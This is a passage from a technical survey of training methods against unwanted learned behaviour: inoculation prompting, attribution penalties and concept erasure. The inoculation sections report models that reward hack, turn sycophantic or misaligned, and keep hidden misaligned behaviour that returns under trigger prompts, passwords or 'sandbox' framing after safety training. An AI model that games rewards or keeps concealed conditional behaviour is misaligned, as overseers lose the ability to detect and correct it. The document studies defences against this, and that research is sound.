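Two groups published the method in October 2025 under an agreed name, inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems whose answers had been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. However, the Spanish instruction also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals, though not that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

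The group then added one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the prompts in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (scoring well on a test while defeating its purpose), and the third contained harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The added sentence made misaligned answers much rarer in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, even when the instruction was absent.

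The prompt's meaning mattered. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also reduced misalignment, while a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error did not. In another test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to associate the name "Alice" with capital letters and "Bob" with Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after this training. This supports the first explanation, since the training changed only what the prompts elicited.

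In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on hard-coded programming solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

The second setting resembles the worked example from the first section. Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, from data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue, but an instruction naming a different concept, such as food, worked much worse.

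The method's effect depended on the prompt's wording in the third setting, where Gemma 2B learned to agree with users about maths. Training with the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less sycophantic, but the effect was much smaller when "Respond" replaced "Behave". In the fourth setting, which used toxic replies from an online forum, four of five prompts reduced harassment.

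Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the undesired trait before training. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with the later benefit, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen-2-7B on the programming task. None of the prompts made the model hard-code answers before training, but they still reduced hard-coding afterwards, much more than irrelevant instructions did.

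Neither explanation accounts for this result alone. Riché and Warncke suggest combining them. During training, the model may quickly learn to link the request with the undesired trait, and then have less need to learn a general version of the trait. When no prompt brings out a trait, *Inoculation Adapters* proposes supplying it through separately trained weights.

The strongest practical result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and training reinforces those that score well. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) tested inoculation prompting in Anthropic's production training. It reduced the misalignment resulting from reward hacking by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

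### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

All these successes rest on tests without the inoculation prompt. The main objection is that such tests can miss conditional behaviour, which stays hidden until a prompt contains certain features. Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation showed how this can happen, and even 5% insecure code was enough. The same group found conditional behaviour after three other ways of adding or reframing data:

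| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a feature of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes with poisoned fish, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions that mention fish or the sea |
| insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% when answering in a Python string |
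| insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions preparing a class |

The rate in the second row is low, so the later training removed most of the problem, though the original model gave no misaligned answers. Later training can be much less effective. Dubiński and colleagues report that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, safety training on conversations brought misalignment in conversation to zero, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples that contrast with harmful ones can even strengthen a harmful effect.

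The teaching requests in the third row resemble inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

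In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. The questions for those 90 answers shared an unusual formatting instruction. When asked its name with that formatting instruction, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, which told them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the inoculation prompt, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%.

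An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced the persona 90% of the time in others. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar prompts, so these rates are not typical of the method.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a possible reason why an instruction with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger. In Qwen2.5 models, similarity of activations was a better predictor of which prompts would bring a behaviour back than similarity of wording or meaning. The finding is correlational and covers two behaviours.

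Dubiński and colleagues also asked why Anthropic's results looked so much better than theirs. One difference is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own responses. To imitate this, they trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written under the inoculation prompt. When they restored that prompt after training, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with a similar form no longer triggered any misalignment. However, Qwen3-32B did not clearly benefit from training on its own answers.

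A second difference is that Anthropic's models reasoned in writing before they answered. Including another model's written reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same data without the reasoning text reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning accounted for only part of the improvement. Both differences may help explain the 75 to 90% reduction. But MacDiarmid and colleagues measured that reduction without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, so these experiments do not show how much conditional behaviour remains in production models.

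Developers could try to make the trigger impossible to type. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English request with a newly trained token and remove the token before deployment. The method worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis of the activations suggests that the harmful behaviour remains in the model, tied to inputs that users cannot reach.

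Users may still get close to that region with ordinary words. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a special quarantine token in its inoculation prompts. On one set of questions, the model's misalignment rate rose from 0.21 by default to between 0.38 and 0.51 when prompts suggested a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation.

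### What a changed prompt does to the measurement

An experimenter who adds a request for the undesired trait during training and removes it for the test also makes the test prompt differ from the training prompt. If the comparison model has similar prompts in training and testing, some of the request's apparent benefit may come from this mismatch rather than from what the request asks for.

Riché and Warncke tested this in seven setups based on the two original papers, using some irrelevant training prompts, such as the fact that honey never spoils. The irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits in most setups, occasionally as much as an inoculation prompt did. For models trained on insecure code, even using different neutral system prompts in training and testing reduced emergent misalignment. But in the Spanish and capitals setup, irrelevant prompts made both traits stronger on unrelated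 questions.

A prompt can also look selective when it has merely stopped the model from learning. If the prompt asks for everything the responses demonstrate and the model complies from the start, the loss can barely fall, so the model learns neither trait.

To weaken the tie to a fixed text, Riché and Warncke rephrased the inoculation prompt thousands of times. When French was the desired trait and playfulness the undesired one, this restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly, as in the last row of the calculation above. In most other setups the undesired trait also returned, and for insecure code, inoculation no longer reduced emergent misalignment. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Shifting the Gradient* that inoculation protects better with a smaller set of prompts.

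Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, works mainly by the intended mechanism. They did only one training run per condition. They recommend including irrelevant prompts as a control and testing with a separate prompt, so that every model faces a similar change in prompt.

### Inoculating only part of the data

When every training example includes the request, the model never sees how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with a small set of clean examples, which show the desired trait without the undesired one. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, works as follows in a typical run with 5,000 training positions:

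1. Select 250 clean examples, or 5% of the total.
2. Repeat each one five times, so that they fill 25% of the positions.
3. Give these copies varied prompts that do not request the undesired trait. Some are neutral, some state irrelevant facts, some ask for the opposite behaviour, and some tell the model to disobey the inoculation prompt.
4. Fill the other 3,750 positions with mixed examples, which show both traits, and add the same inoculation prompt to each.

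In terms of the earlier calculation, the clean examples lower *b* for the undesired trait and raise it for the desired one. The model can then fit the mixed examples by raising *k*.

The researchers tested six combinations of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured leakage on a scale from 0 to 100, as the average strength of the undesired trait under six kinds of prompt that do not ask for it. The two inoculation methods used the same 250 clean examples, while the last column shows models trained on about 5,000 different clean examples.

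| Desired trait | Undesired trait | Every example inoculated | Stratified | Only clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| introducing itself | sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French | capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| stating its confidence | poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| historical context | dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| technical terms | harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
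| advice for different circumstances | dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratification reduced leakage in all six setups. It also raised the average score for the desired trait in five of them, though two of these increases were within the margin of error. The exception was financial advice, where the score for technical terms fell from 87.9 to 80.1. Emergent misalignment also fell in the three setups with harmful advice, from 28.5% to 12.6% for finance, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports, and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine.

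For the financial setup, a separate comparison left out repetition. Leakage was 80.5 with the inoculation prompt on every example, 61.8 when the clean examples had a single neutral prompt, and 44.7 when they had varied prompts. With the full method, which also repeats the clean examples, leakage was 28.6.

Developers who have 250 clean examples could also train on those alone. With as many training steps as the stratified method, this produced less leakage on average, but also less of the desired trait (0.91 against 0.97, where 1 is the level reached with a full set of clean examples). Repeating so few examples so often can also damage a model, and in the financial setup, 287 of 600 responses were too corrupted to score.

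Someone has to decide which examples are clean, and the two possible mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they do. A mixed example in the clean set shows the undesired trait under an ordinary prompt, which the method is meant to prevent. Making this mistake with 5% of the clean set affected only about 60 of the 5,000 positions but raised average leakage from 22.4 to 29.7. At 50%, leakage reached 58.9.

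A clean example among the inoculated ones does little harm, because it only shows the model an unfulfilled request. Replacing half of the inoculated responses with clean ones changed about 1,875 positions, and leakage fell slightly, to 20.1. Developers should therefore accept an example as clean only when they are confident, even if that leaves few clean examples. Repetition helped even when only 1% of the examples were clean. However, the errors in this experiment were random, and a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle kind of bad advice.

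After stratified inoculation, the model's behaviour still depends on the prompt. In each of the three setups with harmful advice, the worst leakage came from prompts built like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice". Directly requesting the undesired trait also still elicits it. In the French setup, the original inoculation prompt produced a capitals score of 90.6. Averaged over the six setups, replacing half of the inoculated responses with clean ones roughly halved the undesired trait under direct requests.

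Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried making the undesired trait depend on a password in the inoculation prompt. In the medical setup, the request for the trait produced 71.0% misaligned answers with the correct password and at most 14.6% with a wrong or missing one. But adding the correct password to an ordinary assistant prompt still produced 25.0% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for the model before fine-tuning.

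It is also unclear whether stratification prevents harmless-looking prompts from triggering broad misalignment, as they did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. When the researchers repeated one of those experiments with Qwen3-32B, 5 of 742 answers were misaligned with ordinary inoculation and 6 of 731 with the stratified version, too few to reveal a difference.

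## Do penalties on a model's explanations change its reasons?

Counterfactual editing and inoculation prompting change the text a model is trained on. With an attribution penalty, people instead mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalizes the model for relying on them. The penalty is based on a measure of reliance, so the method works only if lowering that measure also lowers the reliance itself.

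### The penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured reliance by the input gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes as one number in the input changes. If making a pixel slightly brighter would change the prediction a lot, that pixel has a large gradient. Their loss has three terms:

loss = −Σₙ log p(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

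The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, where p(yₙ) is the probability of the right label. In the second term, xₙⱼ is the *j*th number in the *n*th input, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k* for that input. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked that number as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only marked numbers add to the penalty. The third term is the usual penalty on large weights.

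The penalty shrinks the gradients on irrelevant parts of the input but is not designed to enlarge those on relevant parts, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Even a good model has small gradients on relevant pixels when it is confident, since a slight change to those pixels would not alter the answer.

In the worked example, the gradient of the model's score with respect to the cue is simply the cue's weight *w*꜀, so the simplest penalty is λ*w*꜀². (The formula above also multiplies this by (1 − 2*p*)², which is close to 1 for confident answers.) Minimising the average loss plus this penalty gives these weights:

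| λ | Cue's weight | Reliable feature's weight | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 80% | 80% |

The model's answer follows whichever feature has the larger weight, so at λ = 0.05 the penalty has removed 58% of the cue's weight without changing any answers. The weights are equal at λ = 0.072, and just above that value accuracy in use jumps from 50% to 80%. A developer who watched only the attribution would see steady progress well before the model's behaviour improved.

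Training accuracy falls by 15 points at the same moment. Developers who choose λ by accuracy on held-out data with the same cue would therefore choose zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about equal. In their tests, a tenfold mismatch made little difference, but a much larger penalty left the model guessing at random.

The result depends on which features are marked as irrelevant. If someone marks both, both weights shrink, but the cue's weight stays larger at every λ and accuracy in use stays at 50%. The penalty also fails if the data contains an unmarked copy of the cue, *c*′, as cue edits do. Training can then move all the weight from *c* to *c*′ without raising the training loss. This reduces the attribution to *c* and the penalty to zero, but accuracy in use stays at 50%.

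### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST, a test that many later papers reuse. It consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In training, the shade of the square reveals the digit, but in testing the shade is random. A small network scored 96% on ordinary digits and 55% on the decoy test. When the researchers marked the squares and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

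Another test used tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and three pixels in the top row all have different colours. In the other, neither is true. Without a penalty, the network always learned the rule about corners. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it learn the other rule. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

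The researchers also tried to do without an expert's marks. They trained a model, marked the inputs where its gradients were largest, trained another model with those marks, and repeated the process. This produces several models that reach similar accuracy in different ways. An expert then chooses among them, which requires no marking of pixels but does require recognising which model has the right reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the ordinary accuracy, though later models sometimes began using the squares again.

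### Penalties compared with corrected images

Researchers have since replaced the input gradient with other attribution methods. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) introduced a penalty on Grad-CAM maps, which use an image network's last convolutional layer to score regions of a picture. Another variant uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the trained model. A third uses contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output, layer by layer, into a part due to the marked region and a part due to everything else. Training can also use a reward instead of a penalty. People then mark the relevant region, and the reward pushes the Grad-CAM map towards it.

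*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared these five methods with training on corrected images, which are counterfactual copies of the training images with the same label but random values in place of the cue. DecoyFMNIST adds the grey squares to pictures of clothes. The third dataset contains photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside some of the benign lesions, but the test set has no images with patches.

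| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| no squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| reward on Grad-CAM | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
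| corrected images | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

(The uncorrected model does better on the digits than the one in the 2017 experiment because the two groups used different networks.)

On the digits, all six methods recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the simplest penalty did as well as training on the corrected images. The methods differed more on the clothes, where rewarding the right region had no effect, perhaps because a model can attend to the clothes and still use the square.

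No method raised accuracy on skin lesions, probably because the photographs contain other cues. After the researchers penalised the patches, the attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had marked. The model may have switched from the patches to the corners, or used both from the start.

The methods also differ in training time. On the digits, ordinary training took 96 seconds, training on corrected images took 178, the input-gradient penalty took 492 and influence functions took 1,009. The best penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000 depending on the method and dataset, so developers cannot reuse one method's setting for another.

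Friedrich and colleagues also applied each correction to models that had already trained for 50 passes through the data and learned the cue. All the methods except influence functions and contextual decomposition restored accuracy, so developers can use most of them after discovering a problem, without retraining from scratch.

### Incomplete and misplaced marks

People will not mark every cue perfectly. To imitate this, the researchers marked only half of each square, or an arbitrary rectangle that touched neither the square nor the object. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no correction. An arbitrary mark carries no useful information, so it should not affect accuracy.

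| Method | Digits: full marks | Digits: half marks | Digits: arbitrary | Clothes: full marks | Clothes: half marks | Clothes: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input gradients | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
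| reward | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| corrected images | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

On digits, the input-gradient penalty works nearly as well with half marks as with full ones. Friedrich and colleagues conclude this about half marks in general, but the other results are more mixed. Corrected images lose most of their benefit with half marks because the visible half of each square still reveals the label.

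Half marks succeeded, although an unmarked copy of the cue defeated the penalty in the worked example. The probable reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so it cannot easily ignore grey in one half of a square and respond to it in the other. This would not help with a cue whose copies look quite different, such as a patch and a dark corner.

Penalties on contextual decomposition explanations improved accuracy on digits almost as much with arbitrary marks as with correct ones. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the information in the human's marks, so a good test score does not show that the correction worked as intended. With influence functions, arbitrary marks made the accuracy of some models fall towards chance.

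The penalties needed fewer marked images. The input-gradient penalty overcame the influence of the squares with a few dozen marked images out of 60,000, while the corrected-image method needed considerably more.

### When two explanations disagree

To check whether the models still relied on the squares, Friedrich and colleagues computed a "wrong reason" score. They scaled an attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and measured how much of the marked area exceeded a threshold. They did this with three attribution methods, including LIME, which none of the corrections used in training. LIME hides or changes pieces of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

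| Training on DecoyMNIST | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| penalty on input gradients | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| corrected images | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty had its largest effect on the scores from the attribution method used in training. The zero in the second row is weak evidence that the model ignores the square, because training directly pushed that number down.

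The LIME score of 32.1% doesn't show that the model still follows the square, either. The squares in the test images have random shades, so a model that followed them would often be wrong, yet this one was 98.8% accurate. The LIME score also measures how much of the marked area LIME highlights, not how strongly that area affects the answer. The model trained on corrected images was equally accurate and had an even higher LIME score, although its training did not optimise any attribution method. Much of the 32% may therefore be noise from LIME.

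The accuracy shows that random squares seldom change the answer on these digits, but a weak reliance on the squares could still matter for unclear digits or new kinds of squares. A more direct test would be to change only the square and count how many predictions change, as Xing and colleagues did with the view in chest X-rays.

One response is to penalise explanations from several attribution methods together. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tried four combinations of input gradients, Grad-CAM and influence functions. These lowered most of the scores, but the LIME scores still ranged from 27.9% to 33.1%. Accuracy on digits was about the same as with a single penalty, though it was already so high that there was little left to gain.

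The skin lesion results show the opposite mismatch, with large changes in the explanations but no improvement in test accuracy. Penalising Grad-CAM lowered Grad-CAM's wrong-reason score from 35.2% to 0.9% and LIME's from 63.6% to 34.7%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

### A zero gradient can hide a strong cue

Input gradients measure how a model's output responds to very small changes in the input. In the worked example, the cue is always −1 or +1. Suppose a network replaces *c* in its score with *g*(*c*) = (3*c* − *c*³)/2. Since *g*(1) = 1 and *g*(−1) = −1, every answer and confidence stays the same. But the slope of *g* is (3 − 3*c*²)/2, which is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero on every training example, and the model still follows the cue and scores 50% in use.

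In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for Gaussian-process regression, which fits smooth curves to data. Even if the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the prediction can still change as that feature moves away from those points. The change is small only if the whole function is very smooth. They saw the same pattern in a small network with two inputs. The penalty made the boundary between the classes vertical at each training point, as intended, but the boundary curved between those points. Adding a strong penalty on the network's weights straightened it.

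Smoothness has a price, because it also makes the model less sensitive to features that matter. Heo and colleagues therefore trained models to give the right answer even when the marked region changes:

loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α max ℓ(*f*(*x* + ε*m*), *y*)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, *m* is the mask and ε is a change of limited size. For each example, the method searches the marked region for the change that harms the prediction most. This resembles automatic cue editing, except that the search chooses the edits that currently mislead the model.

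The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group in each dataset. The first dataset is a harder version of the decoy test, in which a simple decoy fills half of the picture, on either side. The second contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, which ordinary models classify using the background.

| Training | Digits beside decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
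| penalty on input gradients | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

When half of the picture is irrelevant, the search can't cover all the possible changes. The penalty acts on all the marked pixels together, but it also weakens the model's response to the useful half.

Measurements on the digits support this account. After training with the penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but still about 26% as large as the gradient on the digit half. Another method, from the same family as the worst-case search, bounds the effect of all permitted changes. It left a much larger gradient of 6.7 on the decoy half, but this was only about 5% of the gradient on the digit half. The attribution to the cue can therefore be small in absolute terms but still substantial relative to the attribution to the digit.

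### When the penalty suppresses good features

On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, which was the purpose of the marks. But accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, a serious drop for a medical test. Average accuracy across the classes does not reflect this drop, since it barely changed, from 77.3% to 76.4%. Adding worst-case changes to the penalty gave a better balance, with 69.6% on the benign images and 70.4% on cancers, but still missed more cancers than ordinary training.

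Heo and colleagues also tested the penalty on photographs of six kinds of object. People had approved the marks showing which regions were irrelevant. The penalty made models relatively less sensitive to those regions but lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the penalty with worst-case changes reduced the sensitivity further, and accuracy was 94.6%.

Penalties that use less precise human information have a similar problem. Hong and colleagues examined methods in which people list some features they know to be good and training penalises the weights on the others. In a linear model, a feature's weight is also its input gradient, so a squared penalty on these weights acts like an attribution penalty that marks every unlisted feature as irrelevant, including the good ones.

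One experiment used two known causes of an outcome, two unlisted causes and one cue. When the cue correlated only with the known causes, all four penalties worked, because the model could get the same information from features it could use freely. When the cue also correlated with the unlisted causes, three of the penalties (on absolute weights, on squared weights, and on a combination of the two) increased the model's dependence on the cue.

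The fourth penalty succeeded. It penalized features less if they had larger estimated causal effects, but the researchers had set this effect to 0.001 for the cue and 1 for every other feature, so the method already included the information about which feature was the cue. In a neural network, the penalties failed even when the cue correlated only with known causes.

The results on real data were mixed. The penalties worked on coloured digits. On sentence pairs, where negation words accompanied contradictions, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also made predictions worse. When the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, the added cues were so closely tied to the outcome that they were hard to remove with penalties.

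### Tests on language models

There appear to be few tests of attribution penalties on transformers, and most use classifiers about the size of BERT. These tests usually reward the model for agreeing with a human rationale (the words a person considers good reasons for the label), so they do not test whether a penalty stops the model from relying on a known cue.

*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) evaluated training on rationales using two classification tasks and six datasets. This training had little effect on ordinary test data but could produce large gains on other datasets. A general list of relevant words could replace rationales marked on individual examples, and marking a small share of the examples could be enough. For the same amount of human time, marking rationales improved performance on unfamiliar data more than labelling additional examples did.

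However, better accuracy does not show that the model uses the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this on a RoBERTa-type model that classified sentences from film reviews, with 15 training runs per method. They trained the model to make one attribution method's output match the rationales, then examined the model with other attribution methods.

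The simplest target was attention in the top layer, which measures how much weight that layer gives each word. The second, attention rollout, combines these weights across all layers. A third target multiplied each input by its gradient. The agreement scores in the table measure how well an attribution method ranks the words in the rationale above the rest, with 50 as chance. DecompX, which traces contributions through the whole network, was not used in training. The last three columns show classification scores (F1), with Movies and Yelp as unfamiliar data.

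| Training | Agreement: top-layer attention | Agreement: DecompX | Original test set | Movies | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| attention, added to the loss | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| attention, strictly enforced | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| rollout, strictly enforced | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| input × gradient, strictly enforced | 63.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

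Adding the attention target to the loss more than doubled the agreement between top-layer attention and the rationales, but agreement measured with DecompX barely changed. Across layers, only the top one had moved closer to the rationales. The model could collect information from other words in lower layers, then attend to the words in the rationales at the top. This resembles the unmarked copy in the worked example, except that the copy is now inside the network.

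The same model did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews, mainly because fewer of its training runs turned out badly. The other attributions hardly changed, so the improvement probably didn't come from greater reliance on the marked words.

The researchers then minimised the prediction loss while requiring the penalty to stay near its lowest achievable value. When the penalty applied to attention, the model could still meet this requirement by changing only its top layer. When it applied to rollout or input × gradient, which depend on the whole network, the results of all the attribution methods changed, so the model's reasons probably did too. But classification got worse on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. The marked words justify the label to a person, but a model may need other words to interpret them correctly. Ferreira and colleagues used only one model and one type of task, and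 their data had no planted cue, so a penalty on a truly misleading word might harm classification less.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, likewise found that highly informative rationales were unlikely to help models classify correctly. Their study also covers attention-based training, so it provides little evidence about penalties on the network as a whole.

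*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses no human marks. It penalises the quarter of the words in each text with the highest attributions. The researchers trained RoBERTa on three kinds of reviews and tested it on Twitter posts. The gap between its scores on the training domains and on Twitter was 0.244, compared with 0.261 when they penalised random words instead. Four rival methods gave gaps between 0.238 and 0.264, and the difference between the new method and the strongest rival was not statistically significant. High attribution alone doesn't identify a spurious cue, because the most informative sentiment words should also have high attributions. The method also measures attribution at the last layer, where the words' representations have already mixed, so it may miss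 the kind of rerouting that Ferreira and colleagues found.

*TAME* (2026) applies attribution to newer language models, but uses it to select training data. It scores the tokens (words or pieces of words) in data that causes emergent misalignment and removes the highest-scoring 40% of the training signal. In a Llama model, this lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, while removing 40% at random left it at 8.0%. In a Qwen model, the rate fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, compared with 6.4% after random removal. Training never rewards a lower attribution score, so it does not push the model to make its attributions look better. These experiments support using attribution to find harmful parts of the data, but they do not test whether penalising attributions would correct a large language model.

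## Does removing a concept from a model's internals remove the strategy?

While an attribution penalty acts on a score, concept ablation acts on the activations themselves, so that later layers cannot read the concept there.

For a single concept direction *v*, it replaces *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. If a concept occupies several directions, developers choose perpendicular vectors of length one that span them and use these as the columns of a matrix *Q*. The formula becomes:

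*h* → *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

*Q*ᵀ*h* measures how far *h* extends along each direction, and multiplying by *Q* turns those measurements into the vector to subtract. The subtraction is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

### Projection in the worked example

Suppose the model in the worked example stores its two features as *h* = *ra* + *cv*, where *a* and *v* are directions of length one. Projecting out *v* leaves *r*(*a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*), which no longer contains the cue. If *a* is perpendicular to *v*, the reliable feature is unchanged. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, *a*·*v* is 0.5, and the reliable feature loses a quarter (0.5²) of its squared length. At 30 degrees it loses three quarters.

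Without noise, a later layer can make up for the loss with a larger weight. At 60 degrees the weight would rise from 1.39 to 1.60. Real activations contain noise, which the larger weight would amplify too.

The cue disappears completely only because the model stores it along *v* and nowhere else. If the model also stored a copy along another direction, it would use that copy instead, as happened with cue edits and attribution penalties.

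### What linear erasure guarantees

Developers rarely know *v* in advance. A common estimate is the mean activation on inputs with the concept minus the mean on inputs without it. *LEACE* (2023) shows what removing such a difference achieves. No linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. The method makes the smallest change that equalises the means:

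*h* → *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean activation, and *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after this rescaling, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In one test, researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between how often it was right for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158. The erasure method's guarantee covers only linear predictions of gender, so a retrained classifier may still use the remaining information in ways that widen the gap.

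In the worked example, *r* and *c* agree 77% of the time in training because both usually match the label. The difference between the means therefore points partly along the reliable feature, and LEACE leaves a single number, *r* − 0.54*c*. This number is uncorrelated with the cue, but its covariance with the label is only 0.11, compared with 0.60 for *r*. A linear classifier trained on it still scores 80% in use, but its confidence is only 54% when the features agree and 62% when they differ.

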